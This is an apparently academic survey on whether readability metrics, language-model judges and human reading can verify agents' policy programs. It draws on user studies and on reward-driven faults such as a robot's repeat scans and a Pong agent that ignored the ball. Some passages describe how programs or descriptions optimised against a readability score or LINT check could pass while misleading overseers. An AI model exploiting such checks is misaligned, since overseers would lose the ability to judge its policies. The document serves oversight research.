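A name has a surprisal of 1 bit if the model gave it a one in two chance of coming next, and 10 bits if the model gave it a one in 1,024 chance. Wang and Barr combine five measures of this kind with six other features, including line length and how widely the meanings of the names are scattered. More surprising code gets a lower readability score. In their illustration, names that suit the surrounding code have lower surprisal than vague, misleading or scrambled ones. The score should therefore catch a name like `smoothArea` in code that has nothing to do with areas, but it would probably miss `confirm_scan`, because names like that are expected in code for a parcel depot.

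Across 1,100 samples that people had rated, the models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.638 with the ratings, compared with 0.537 for the best competitor. Each set of ratings was left out when fitting the model that predicted it. Predictions of ratings are therefore improving, but the ratings are noisy. According to *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, up to a third of the evaluations in existing collections are self-contradictory.

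### 121 metrics and one set of readers

Scalabrino and colleagues compared their readers' claims and answers with 121 metrics to find out whether any metric predicts understanding itself. Of these metrics, 105 described the code, 11 its documentation and five the reader's experience. The code metrics included cyclomatic complexity and the features of Buse and Weimer's model.

None of the 121 metrics captured either claimed or tested understanding. Muñoz Barón and colleagues, summarising these results, report that only one metric correlated even weakly with time (0.11), and only eight with readers' own judgements, the strongest at −0.13. Scalabrino and colleagues also combined metrics in statistical models, which did better than single metrics but not well enough for practical use.

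A reanalysis presented at MSR 2018, a conference on data from software projects, produced somewhat more hopeful results. Asher Trockman and colleagues took the first release of the data, with 324 evaluations by 46 developers, and used LASSO regression to predict which evaluations would count as understood. LASSO penalises the total size of the weights given to the metrics, so metrics that add little drop out. Without that penalty, a model with 121 candidate metrics and only a few hundred evaluations could fit the noise. They found a small but statistically significant relationship between features of the code and understanding, and concluded that a useful metric might be possible with more data.

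The two analyses are compatible because a combination of metrics can do better than chance and still help little in deciding whether a particular overseer has understood a particular program.

### Reading time, ratings and right answers

Muñoz Barón and colleagues used more data but tested only one metric, cognitive complexity. They found ten earlier experiments whose code and results they could obtain, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations. For each experiment, they correlated each snippet's cognitive complexity with its average result, then combined the correlations.

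If the metric works, higher complexity should go with longer times, lower ratings and fewer right answers.

| What the experiments measured | Combined correlation | Range across experiments | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 327 |
| Ratings of how understandable the code is | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 | 203 |
| Right answers | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 | 269 |

Cognitive complexity predicts how long people take on a piece of code fairly well, and how they rate it less well. Its correlation with correct answers is only −0.13, so it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in correctness between snippets. In at least one experiment, people did better on the more complex code.

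Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers may have made up for harder code by spending more time on it. If so, overseers who can take as long as they need might do the same, but only if they notice that the code is hard. The analysis also contains almost no evidence about finding faults. The one experiment in which people looked for bugs, the naming study by Hofmeister and colleagues, contributed only the time people took on six snippets.

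Most of the snippets were also simple. In nine of the ten experiments, the highest cognitive complexity was 16 or less. The nested parcel program, at 21, is above that range, and large decision trees are far above it.

The correlation with time is much higher than anything Scalabrino and colleagues found, probably in part because averaging the times for each snippet smooths out large differences in speed and experience between readers. If differences between snippets account for a tenth of the variation in individual reading times, a metric that has a correlation of 0.54 with the averages would have a correlation of only about 0.17 with individual times. Averages are the right measure for choosing a coding style for a large team, but the lower figure is more relevant to a single overseer with a single program.

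### Predicting which of two programs is easier

De Silva and colleagues suspected that researchers had set the wrong task. To score one piece of code, a model must learn a scale that readers use inconsistently. It doesn't need that scale if it only has to judge which of two pieces is easier, or whether they are about equal.

They tested ten types of model, including two language models, on both tasks, using Scalabrino and colleagues' methods and Buse and Weimer's snippets. For each task, they measured how much a model improved on the better of two trivial strategies, guessing at random and always giving the most common answer. Models that scored one piece of code at a time often failed to beat these strategies, and their average improvement was at most 33.4%. When predicting how readers as a group would compare two snippets, models beat the trivial strategies in 96.8% of the configurations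 tested, by up to 159.8%. Results were less consistent when models predicted one developer's judgement.

The percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a trivial strategy that does well leaves little room for improvement. For example, most readers claimed to understand 41 of the 50 methods, so a model that always predicts "understood" scores about 0.74 out of 1 on the researchers' accuracy measure. A perfect model could improve on that by only 35%. An improvement of 159.8% is possible only if the trivial strategy scores below 0.39. Still, comparison seems to be the easier task, since the models often failed to beat guessing on the other task.

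In a survey, 38 practitioners also preferred comparisons for tasks such as code review. A comparison could help developers decide whether to give an overseer the flat or the nested version of a policy, although the models were trained on pairs of unrelated snippets, not on two versions of the same program. The comparison cannot show that the easier version is easy enough. Of the roughly 12,500 human measurements in the study, 12,100 were readability ratings, which record how code looks to people.

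### Why predicting ratings is not enough

A metric that predicts readability ratings may not predict verification, even if people who rate code as readable tend to verify it better, because two positive correlations don't guarantee a third unless they are very strong. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.63 with ratings, about what Wang and Barr achieved, and ratings have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure that may well be too high) with how often readers give the right verdict. The correlation between the metric and right verdicts could then be anything from −0.55 to 0.93.

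In Lubo Argumedo's experiment on nesting, a metric that penalised nesting would have predicted the readability ratings well but would barely have predicted the verdicts on correctness.

One reason is that readability and complexity metrics don't take into account what people want from the program. The parcel robot's program would be acceptable in a depot whose managers wanted idle robots to keep testing their scanners, but every metric would give it the same score there.

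Whether a reader can find a program's fault depends on how easy that fault is to notice, but a metric gives the program a single score regardless. This is a limitation even if the metric is used only to predict whether a reader could find the fault, not to locate it.

A single readability score can hide differences in the kinds of problems code has. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared Python functions written by people with functions that GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and other language models wrote for the same 2,735 tasks. The two groups had similar readability scores, but examining the code showed that the models' functions had a distinctive set of problems, including needlessly complex structure, redundant comments and calls to unfamiliar libraries.

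### Language models as judges of readability

Developers could also ask a language model to rate a program's readability. Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CoReEval to test this. Ten models scored 656 snippets under many instructions, for 1.4 million evaluations in total.

The language models rated 65% of the snippets readable, while human raters did so for 44%. The models' scores correlated with people's at 0.25 in Java and at about zero in Python and in CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. An older model based on counted features did slightly better in Java, at 0.31. When the language models explained their scores, more than 80% of the points they raised were about comments, naming, indentation and structure, and only 8% were about clarity. Giving the models a list of criteria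 that developers care about made them mention those criteria far more often, but overall it did not bring their scores closer to people's.

These models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better in Wang and Barr's comparison, with an average correlation of 0.537, ranging from 0.206 on Buse and Weimer's snippets to 0.759 on another set. For one snippet, it listed a short name, unexplained values and an overlong line, then gave a score of 18 out of 20, while the students' average was 2.6 out of 5.

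A language model that agrees with people's ratings of code may still be unable to tell which code people will understand. In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the questions that Scalabrino and colleagues had asked human readers, and checked whether the models and the people understood the same methods.

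Rong and colleagues describe the result as partial alignment and emphasise F1 scores of up to about 73%. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found.) But about 57% of the methods counted as understood by people, so a judge that called every method understandable would have an F1 of 72.6%. Several of the models' results on a related test, which used summaries of the code, are exactly 72.6%. A measure that is harder to inflate this way is the chance that the judge ranks an understood method above one that was not understood. On the original questions this ranged from 47% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The models were again old or small, so a current one might do better, but there is no good evidence yet that a language model's own success with a program predicts an overseer's.

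### What a displayed score does to the reader

Even a meaningless metric can affect people who see it. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave 43 software engineering students three Java methods in an editor that displayed a made-up "understandability" value next to the code, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). For all three methods, 20 of the students saw a 4 and the other 23 saw an 8. If students asked, the experimenter told them that experts had developed the metric.

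The students' task resembled verification. For each of five inputs, they wrote what the method should return according to its documentation and what it would actually return, knowing there might be bugs. Then they rated how hard the method was on the same scale from 0 to 10.

Students who had seen a value of 4 for each method gave the three methods an average total rating of 15.4, while those who had seen an 8 gave them 20.8, a large effect (d = −1.29). The displayed values differed by 12 points over the three methods, so the 5.4-point difference in ratings was almost half as large. The displayed value had this effect even though the students had just spent considerable time working through the code.

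A score combining the students' speed and accuracy was the same in both groups, 0.37 out of 1, though the study was small and could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The students also had 30 answers to fill in, so they could not stop when the code seemed easy. An overseer decides when to stop reading, so a reassuring score might well shorten the check. Nobody has tested this, but there is no downside to hiding the score until the overseer has reached a verdict.

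The result also suggests that people's ratings of code can be misleading evidence for a metric. If the raters can see the code's score, or have heard that the metric is reliable, their ratings will tend to agree with the score whether or not the metric is any good.

### Edits that are meant to make code readable

AI coding agents sometimes rewrite code with the stated aim of making it easier to read. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.4 million changes by agents for words like "readability" and "clarity", and calculated metrics before and after 403 changes to Python code.

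The edits mostly made the code worse by these metrics. The maintainability index fell in 56.1% of cases. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%, even though complex or overlong logic was the problem agents most often set out to fix. The number of lines rose in 71.5%.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that developers should not accept such edits automatically, which is sensible in any case. But no one read the code before and after to see whether it had become easier to understand. The agents may have failed to improve the code, or they may have improved it in ways that worsen its scores on these metrics. The researchers acknowledge that the metrics may miss qualities such as clarity of intent. They also note that some of the changes may have included unrelated work, such as a new feature, which would add lines and branches.

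A reasonable edit to the parcel robot's program can raise its measured complexity. Suppose an agent leaves the first two rules in the main program and moves the other four into a helper function called `handle_parcels`. Some readers would find this clearer. But every function starts with a cyclomatic complexity of one, so the total rises from 6 to 7, with 3 in the main program and 4 in the helper. The extra lines would also lower the maintainability index.

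*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) treats the finding as a reason to combine several metrics into one score, which would depend less on the quirks of any one formula. The combined score would not settle which explanation is right, because that requires testing with readers.

### Selecting programs for their scores

This section has so far considered code whose authors were not trying to raise its score, but policy programs may come to be written with that aim. Scalabrino and colleagues suggest that an automatic search for better code could use a measure of understandability as its target. Wang and Barr propose that readability scores could guide the training of language models and help agents optimise code. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) already describes steering models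 directly, using comment density, naming and cyclomatic complexity to represent readability.

There is a general argument that a score becomes weaker evidence once programs are selected for it:

1. A high score is evidence that a program is easy to understand because the two tend to go together in ordinary code.
2. The score depends on features that can change without making the program any easier to understand.
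3. Selection for the score favours any change that raises it, whether or not the change helps a reader.
4. So among selected programs, more of the high scores come from changes that don't help.

Therefore a high score tells an overseer less about a selected program than it would about an ordinary one.

In the meta-analysis, the evidence that metric scores go together with understanding in ordinary code was reasonably good for reading time but poor for right answers. Suppose a search generates 1,000 versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best cognitive complexity score. That version will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations better than average. If the relationships are linear, the expected gain on any other measure is 3.2 times its correlation with cognitive complexity, or about 1.7 standard deviations for reading time and 0.4 for right answers. People would read the selected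 program much faster but understand it only slightly better, and they might easily mistake the faster reading for better understanding.

This calculation assumes that the search only picks from ordinary programs. A language model that can see the score may find changes that nobody was making before, such as moving rules into helper functions. Moving four of the parcel robot's rules into `handle_parcels` lowers the highest cognitive complexity of any single function from 7 to 5, and a tool that checks functions one at a time would report this as an improvement. The overseer still has to check all six rules, and may now trust the helper's name instead of reading its code.

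The problem is worse if policies are selected for reward as well as readability, as they usually would be. The fifth rule adds only one point of complexity and multiplies the robot's reward by seven in an ordinary hour. A search that selects for both will keep the rule and favor the tidiest version of it.

Nobody appears to have tested the conclusion by measuring how well people understand programs before and after selection for a readability score. The argument is also weaker when the selection is weaker, so the best defense of metrics is that they can still be useful for rejecting the worst programs. Rejecting the lowest-scoring tenth of a batch raises the average score by only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for keeping only the best of 1,000, so it creates far less pressure to exploit the formula. Even a crude metric is enough to identify a decision tree with a cognitive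 complexity of 10,240 as too much to read line by line.

Wang and Barr's results give this reply some support. They damaged 200 real classes in 13 ways, such as scrambling names, inserting irrelevant code and removing line breaks. Their metric scored the damaged version lower than the original in 93.8% of Java cases and 87.6% of Python cases. Metrics can evidently detect crude damage when the two versions' scores can be compared, but without an original they can miss even very bad code. In another of Wang and Barr's examples, a program that finds the day of the week hides a table of numbers inside a piece of text. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest mark, yet four established readability models ranked it above roughly three quarters or more of the code in the collection.

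A metric used to filter programs can also become a target for optimization. If a language model receives the score each time its program fails and can retry until it passes, the programs that reach the overseer have been selected for their scores. To avoid this, developers could limit the number of attempts or return a failed program without saying which metric it failed.

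## What people understood when policy programs were put in front of them

Most of the evidence so far comes from people reading ordinary software. Researchers have rarely shown people a policy program and checked what they understood. Bashir and colleagues did this with programs for two games and describe their work as the first systematic evaluation of its kind. Prasad, Austen and colleagues came closer to an overseer's job in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, where they asked people which of several rules matched a description, but those rules did not control an agent.

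### Nine programs for two games

One of the games is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train units and attack their opponent. A MicroRTS policy runs at every step of the game and assigns actions to the player's units. A computer search produced the following program, which Bashir and colleagues picked at random for their study. It appears here without its brackets, and the notes after the # signs are not part of the program.

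```
for each unit u
    for each unit u
        u.harvest(2)            # up to two workers gather resources
        u.idle()                # stay put
    u.train(Light, Up, 25)      # produce light fighters, 25 at most
    u.train(Worker, Right, 4)   # produce workers, four at most
    u.attack(Closest)           # go for the nearest enemy
    for each unit u
        u.train(Heavy, Up, 3)   # produce heavy fighters, three at most
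    for each unit u
        u.build(Barracks, Up, 1)   # put up one barracks
```

The program's words are plain, but its behavior depends on rules that the text doesn't show. A command has no effect on a unit that can't carry it out, and a unit keeps the first action it receives, so earlier lines take priority. The command `idle` tells a unit to stay where it is and attack only enemies within range. Someone who has only the program can't tell whether `idle` counts as an action when no enemy is in range. If it does, no fighting unit will ever carry out `attack(Closest)`, and the army will stay where it is; otherwise, the army will advance on the enemy.

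The other game was Karel the Robot, with one program for each of five tasks. Participants came from the mailing lists of two computing science departments and were about 23 years old on average. On a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the MicroRTS group rated their programming experience at 1.8 and the Karel group at 2.7. Everyone read a tutorial on their game and its language and answered review questions before starting.

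Participants rated each program's interpretability from 1 to 5, then chose the video that best matched its behaviour. The MicroRTS group also saw a longer version of each program, with 12 extra lines that don't affect what the units do. Bashir and colleagues report 60 participants for MicroRTS and 33 for Karel, but their published averages are consistent with 63 and 32 sets of answers.

| Program | Lines | Average rating | Right video |
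|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS 1 | 11 | 3.9 | 56% |
| MicroRTS 2 | 11 | 3.9 | 59% |
| MicroRTS 1 with useless lines | 23 | 3.4 | 49% |
| MicroRTS 2 with useless lines | 23 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Karel: StairClimber | 5 | 4.3 | 75% |
| Karel: Maze | 7 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Karel: Seeder | 12 | 2.5 | 66% |
| Karel: FourCorners | 12 | 2.9 | 56% |
| Karel: TopOff | 14 | 3.1 | 31% |

More than 40% of people chose the wrong video for each of the two original MicroRTS programs, even though the programs' average rating was 3.9, which suggests they were fairly easy to interpret. A quarter of readers misinterpreted even the five-line StairClimber program.

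Bashir and colleagues don't state how many videos each question offered, so it is hard to say how good 56% or 59% is. With two videos, guessing would be right half the time, and neither result would be clearly better than that. With four, guessing would be right 25% of the time, and if everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, only about 41% and 45% of people knew it. Some participants also said they could easily rule out certain videos for Seeder, which may explain why it did well despite having the lowest rating.

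TopOff had by far the worst result. The robot has to add one marker to every marker it finds along the bottom row of a grid. Only 10 of 32 people chose the right video, and with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 18% to 49%, which includes the chance level for three or four videos. Here is the program:

```
DEF run
    move
    REPEAT 10
        IF markersPresent
            WHILE rightIsClear
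                move
                move
            putMarker
            WHILE not leftIsClear
                turnLeft
                move
                turnLeft
                move
                turnRight
        move
```

The robot starts in the bottom-left corner. If it faces along the row, it has a wall on its right and open floor on its left, so the conditions of both `WHILE` loops are false and neither loop runs. Nine of the 14 lines therefore do nothing. The remaining lines make the robot go along the row and add a marker wherever there already is one. A reader who doesn't notice this will try to picture the robot turning and wandering off. The loops don't lower the reward, so nothing in the search that produced the program favored removing them, and other programs found by search are likely to contain similar clutter.

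People misread TopOff more than any other program, yet its rating was slightly higher than those of FourCorners and Seeder, for which roughly twice as many people chose the right video.

The extra lines in the MicroRTS programs significantly lowered the ratings. The share of correct answers also fell, by 6 percentage points for one program and 19 for the other, but neither drop was statistically significant. The larger drop could easily be real, since the study was barely big enough to detect a difference of that size.

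A video shows only one run, so people can pick the right video without understanding the whole program. Suppose the videos show the parcel robot in a busy hour, when it always has a parcel to fetch. Someone who missed the fifth rule would still pick the right video, because the rule never applies during that hour.

### Describing a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues also used their study to test an automatic measure, the LINT score (for "LLM-based interpretability"). A program gets a high score if its behaviour survives translation into ordinary language and back:

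1. A language model reads the program and describes how the agent behaves, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
2. Another copy of the model checks that the description respects those limits.
3. A further copy, which sees the description but not the program, writes a new program from it.
4. A computer runs the original program π and the rebuilt program π′ on a set S of states and compares their actions.

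The score is the share of states in which the two programs agree:

LINT = (number of states s in S with π(s) = π′(s)) / (number of states in S)

The researchers averaged five attempts per score, all with GPT-4. They also tried a version that compares the two programs' rewards.

Suppose a model's description of the parcel robot leaves out the fifth rule, which makes the robot scan repeatedly when it has no work. A robot rebuilt from that description would wait instead. If the rule applies in 50 of 1,000 recorded states, the description still scores 0.95, although it omits the policy's only fault. Including the rule raises the score to 1, but the policy is still faulty. A high LINT score therefore doesn't show that a policy is acceptable, or even that its description includes what an overseer most needs to know.

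In *LINT*, Bashir (2024) first tested the score without human readers, on programs made deliberately hard to read. Bashir said user studies should remain the gold standard. In the later experiments, useless code again lowered the score, from 0.72 to 0.58 on average for MicroRTS and from 0.33 to 0.09 for Karel.

LINT's link with human readers was weaker. Across individual answers, its correlation with ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. Its correlation with right answers was 0.20 for Karel and 0.13 for MicroRTS, so it accounted for about 4% and 2% of the variation in whether a person was right. All four correlations were statistically significant, but the tests treated about 400 answers as independent evidence about the score, even though the answers concerned only nine programs.

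LINT did better than asking GPT-4 to rate a program's interpretability directly. Those direct ratings had almost no correlation with people's answers, and GPT-4 rated both MicroRTS programs more interpretable after the researchers added the useless lines.

Bashir and colleagues also conclude that counts of lines, loops and conditions can't reliably measure interpretability. Their main evidence is a comparison of three ordinary C programs with three equivalents from a contest for unreadable code. The contest entries are shorter, so a line count ranks them as easier to read. This is a fair objection to line counts in general, but no participant read these programs, and the researchers assumed an interpretability of 1 for each ordinary program and 0 for each contest entry.

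Across the nine policy programs that people read, the number of lines correlated with understanding about as strongly as LINT did. The table gives correlations calculated from the published average for each program. A negative correlation for lines means that people understood longer programs less well.

| Correlation with | LINT | Number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Karel ratings | 0.96 | −0.89 |
| Karel right answers | 0.66 | −0.82 |
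| MicroRTS ratings | 0.84 | −0.97 |
| MicroRTS right answers | 0.87 | −0.87 |

These figures are very rough because they come from five Karel programs and four MicroRTS programs. The study gives little reason to prefer LINT over line count for programs of this kind, though it doesn't show that line count is a good measure. LINT's advantage would appear with short but cryptic programs, and nobody has tested it on those with readers.

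The score may also become a worse measure of what people understand as language models improve. GPT-4, which is far behind current models, almost never rebuilt the FourCorners or Seeder programs, with scores of 0.01 and 0.02. A current model might rebuild both perfectly, but people would find them no easier to read. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that LINT assumes a language model's knowledge, which may differ from that of the person reading the program.

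They also warn against optimising for LINT. The describing model might then produce text that the rebuilding model can turn back into the program but people can't follow, for instance by using odd phrases to stand for particular pieces of code. The only protection is the check on the description's wording, and optimisation would favour descriptions that get past it.

### Other tests with people since 2025

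Few other recent studies have tested whether people understand a policy from its rules. The closest are the two Ms. Pac-Man studies, in which people worked out a decision tree's action in four states. Qian and Zhao recruited people with training in reinforcement learning for theirs. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and none has a meaningful name.

Qian and colleagues give a worked example. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is above the limit of 0.81, so the reader takes the right branch. Feature 7 is 0, below its limit of 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below its limit of 20.08, so the reader goes left twice and reaches action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man is running towards a ghost or away from it, so a perfect score would show that the tree is easy to simulate, but not that anyone could verify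 it.

Other studies replaced the policy's rules with something easier to understand. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes tests of summaries and explanations with 20 and 21 people. The summaries helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinate. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava et al. (2026) found that people did the task better themselves when given rules in ordinary language that were learned along with a policy, though a person can benefit from a rule in this way without checking it.

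An experiment in *What do we even know about interpretability?* suggests that presentation affects how people rely on a model even when the logic is identical, though it did not test an agent's policy. It compared two equivalent forms of one model. One form lists combinations of conditions, any of which is enough for a "yes", and the other adds up a score. People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the score used numbers that were not whole, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the list. A policy that looks simple may therefore encourage people to trust it too much.

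### Choosing a policy by reading it or by judging cases

Prasad and colleagues studied how people decide which rule to accept. One of their experiments used access-control policies, which state who may do what to which resource. For instance, a gradebook policy might let teaching assistants grade assignments once students have submitted them.

"Policy" here means an access-control policy, which gives a verdict, such as allow or refuse, on someone else's request. An agent's policy chooses among the agent's own actions, and each action affects which states come next. The two look similar when written down because both consist of conditions that lead to a decision, and in both a reader can easily miss how the conditions overlap, as when a teaching assistant is also a student.

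The researchers built a tool called PICK, which starts with several candidate rules that a language model might have written from someone's description. It looks for cases that the candidates treat differently. For example, a teaching assistant who is also a student might ask to grade a submitted assignment. The user says whether the rule should allow each case, and PICK eliminates any candidate that conflicts with two of these verdicts. In the experiments, a candidate also needed at least four approvals to win. If no candidate survives, the user learns that something is wrong with the candidates, the description or their own judgements.

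The participants were paid online workers with programming experience. Each of three descriptions had four candidate policies: one that was correct, one that allowed too much, one that allowed too little, and one that did some of both. One group of 50 read the candidates and chose one. Two other groups of 50 judged cases, one group with the candidates on screen and the other without. The table shows how many people ended up with the correct policy.

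| Description | Read candidates | Judged cases, candidates shown | Judged cases, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% (p = 0.016) | 70% (p = 0.005) |
| Gradebook | 46% | 68% (p = 0.043) | 66% (p = 0.070) |
| Firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% (p = 0.23) | 64% (p = 0.11) |

Each p-value compares a group with the people who only read. Three of the six differences were significant, and only the one with p = 0.005 would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests. But the groups that judged cases did better than the readers in all six comparisons. Across the three descriptions, 65% and 67% of their answers were correct, compared with 44% of the readers' answers. Showing the candidates made no significant difference.

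The two methods also seem to lead to different mistakes. People who judged cases were two to four times as likely as readers to reject every candidate, while readers who went wrong mostly chose a policy close to the right one. Prasad and colleagues did not plan this comparison or test its significance. If the pattern is real, judging cases is safer than the table suggests, because ending up with no policy is a nuisance, but a slightly too generous policy may go unnoticed until the wrong person uses it.

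### Four patterns for dates, all of them wrong

An overseer has no guarantee that any of the programs on offer is acceptable. Prasad and colleagues included one task without that guarantee in an experiment with regular expressions, compact patterns that describe valid text. They set up the groups as they had for access control.

| Pattern for | Read candidates | Judged cases, candidates shown | Judged cases, candidates hidden |
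|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Judging cases made a large and clearly significant difference for the *a* and *b* words and for the dates. For times, only the group that didn't see the candidates did significantly better than readers, and for variable names neither group did.

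In the dates task, readers could say that no candidate was correct, but only 13 of 50 did. The most popular choice, with 19 votes, was a long pattern that accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. A reader can see that 04/31/2026 isn't a date without knowing regular expressions, but to find this mistake in the pattern, they have to check three groups of months and the range of days attached to each.

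Experienced readers made such mistakes too. Thirteen of the readers said they regularly used regular expressions, and none of them got both the dates and the *a* and *b* words right.

Part of the improvement on dates may come from a general readiness to reject every candidate, which was the right answer in that task. The same readiness led to errors in the access-control experiment. It can't fully explain the improvement, because judging cases helped just as much with the *a* and *b* words, where one candidate was correct.

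### Judging sequences of events

A third experiment used linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later". Each case is a sequence of states, so of the three experiments, this one is closest to watching an agent.

Fifty people who were not assumed to know the notation judged sequences of coloured lights against three statements, without seeing the formulas. Prasad and colleagues compared them with people in two earlier studies who had learned the notation and wrote formulas for the same statements. The novices' judgments led to the correct formula 56% of the time, while the trained people wrote it 43% of the time in one study and 44% in the other. The novices did clearly better on only one statement, that the red light is on exactly once.

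The comparison favors the novices, because writing a formula from scratch is harder than choosing among ready-made ones that include the right answer. Still, people could make that choice without reading any formulas. Those who reached the right answer judged a median of only 8 cases with three candidates, 16 with seven and 14 with nine.

### What the experiments show together

The case for checking a policy by reading it depends on people understanding readable code. These experiments are the most direct evidence so far against that premise. The programs were tiny and most of the languages were designed to be simple, yet large minorities of participants, and sometimes majorities, got them wrong. The good ratings for the original MicroRTS programs also fit the earlier finding that people often claim to understand code they have misread.

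However, neither set of experiments measured whether people could verify an agent's policy. The MicroRTS and Karel participants read real agents' policies, but nobody asked them whether the agent was doing what it should. Prasad and colleagues gave people a statement of what was wanted and had them accept or reject rules, but there was no agent and no reward that a rule could exploit.

A trained overseer would probably do better than these participants. The MicroRTS group were close to beginners, and the online workers earned about five dollars for half an hour and had nothing at stake. But overseers could also make more errors if they had to check larger programs. No policy program in the studies by Bashir and colleagues had more than 23 lines, while Prasad and colleagues point out that real access-control policies can cover hundreds of roles. These results don't show which effect is larger,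 so they don't provide an error rate for overseers.

The advantage of judging cases is better supported because Prasad and colleagues compared groups doing the same task. In all 14 comparisons for access control and regular expressions, people who judged cases did better than people who read, although six of the differences could be due to chance.

### Judging cases for an agent's policy

The parcel robot shows how this might work for an agent. Its program uses six yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 64 ways. A computer can check all 64 to compare the program with a copy that lacks the fifth rule. The two programs produce different actions in only three combinations, all with an idle robot and a free scanner. An overseer who checked a few combinations at random would probably miss these, but a tool like PICK would select them and present the overseer with a question such as "If nobody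 is near, the battery is fine, no parcel is waiting and the robot has already scanned its last parcel, should it scan that parcel again or wait?"

The question describes what the robot does, so the overseer doesn't have to interpret a name like `confirm_scan`. It also stays the same length no matter how long the program is.

The method needs a language in which a computer can work out exactly where two programs differ. Lists of conditions like the parcel program qualify. No general procedure can do this for unrestricted Python, so a tool would have to try many states and might miss some where the programs differ.

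People must also be able to judge the cases they are shown. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries partly because people struggle to tell whether a query's result is right. Someone who knows little about MicroRTS would have the same trouble deciding whether a unit should harvest or attack. Even in the parcel depot, one extra scan may look harmless, while an hour of extra scans would be much harder to approve. This is a reason to show sequences, as the temporal-logic experiment did.

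The biggest difficulty is that at least one candidate has to be free of the fault. The four date patterns were mostly wrong in different ways, so the differences between them helped expose the errors. But if a depot trains several policies on a reward that counts scans, they may all scan parcels repeatedly. They would then give an idle robot the same action, and a tool that looks for differences would not generate a question about it.

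One remedy is to generate candidates by making small changes to the program's text, which is one of the methods Prasad and colleagues list. Deleting the parcel robot's rules one at a time would produce a version without the fifth rule, and the overseer would get the question about the idle robot even if nobody had suspected a problem. But deletion can't reveal a missing rule. If the program had no rule about stopping for people, none of the shortened versions would have one either, so comparing them wouldn't draw attention to the person standing in the robot's way.

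## Finding misaligned logic as a detection problem

The program that earned the most reward could still make a robot scan parcels twice or keep driving when a person is near. Such a program may contain no bug in the usual sense, because misaligned logic goes against what the overseer intended rather than what the program's author intended.

If a search or training process produced the program, there is no author with intentions, and the nearest equivalent to those intentions is the reward. Bugs tend to lower the reward. For example, if the charging rule comes too late in the list, the robot's battery runs flat and the scanning stops. A search for high reward therefore removes many bugs before an overseer sees the program, but it keeps any misaligned logic that raises the reward.

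### Four kinds of misaligned logic

Four broad kinds of fault cover much of what can go wrong in a list of rules. In each of these examples, the fault lets the parcel robot record more scans.

| Kind | In the parcel robot's program | Why it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | An idle robot scans its last parcel again | Repeat scans count |
| Missing constraint | No rule makes the robot stop for people | It never has to pause |
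| Wrong priority | The rule about people comes after the rule about fetching parcels | It pauses only when there is nothing to fetch |
| Wrong threshold | The robot charges at 3% instead of 15% | It makes fewer trips to the charger |

Charging at 3% wears out the battery sooner, which costs the depot money but doesn't affect the reward.

A reader can question the rule about repeat scans, but no line looks wrong when a rule is missing or misplaced. A wrong threshold can be just as hard to notice, because only someone who knows about batteries would object to 3%.

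### A Pong player that ignored the ball

Reading a policy has exposed a fault of this sort in at least one real case. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong and eight other Atari games. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The agents turn the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed, and choose an action with a decision tree.

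The Pong agent scored well, but when the researchers looked at the tree's path to a particular move, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then watched the opponent more closely and found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99, so an agent can play well by tracking either.

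To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's scores fell to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary neural-network agents fell just as far, although their "importance maps", which mark the parts of the screen that influence a decision, had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the objects an agent could use, the agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

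This is good evidence that reading a policy can reveal something that scores and importance maps don't show. But reading only raised the suspicion, and confirming it took an experiment. The readers had also built the method, and they knew what a Pong player ought to watch. Kohler and colleagues list detecting misalignment among the uses of interpretable policies, but they cite only this case and one other paper. A few successes can't show how often readers miss such faults, or how often they suspect faults that aren't there.

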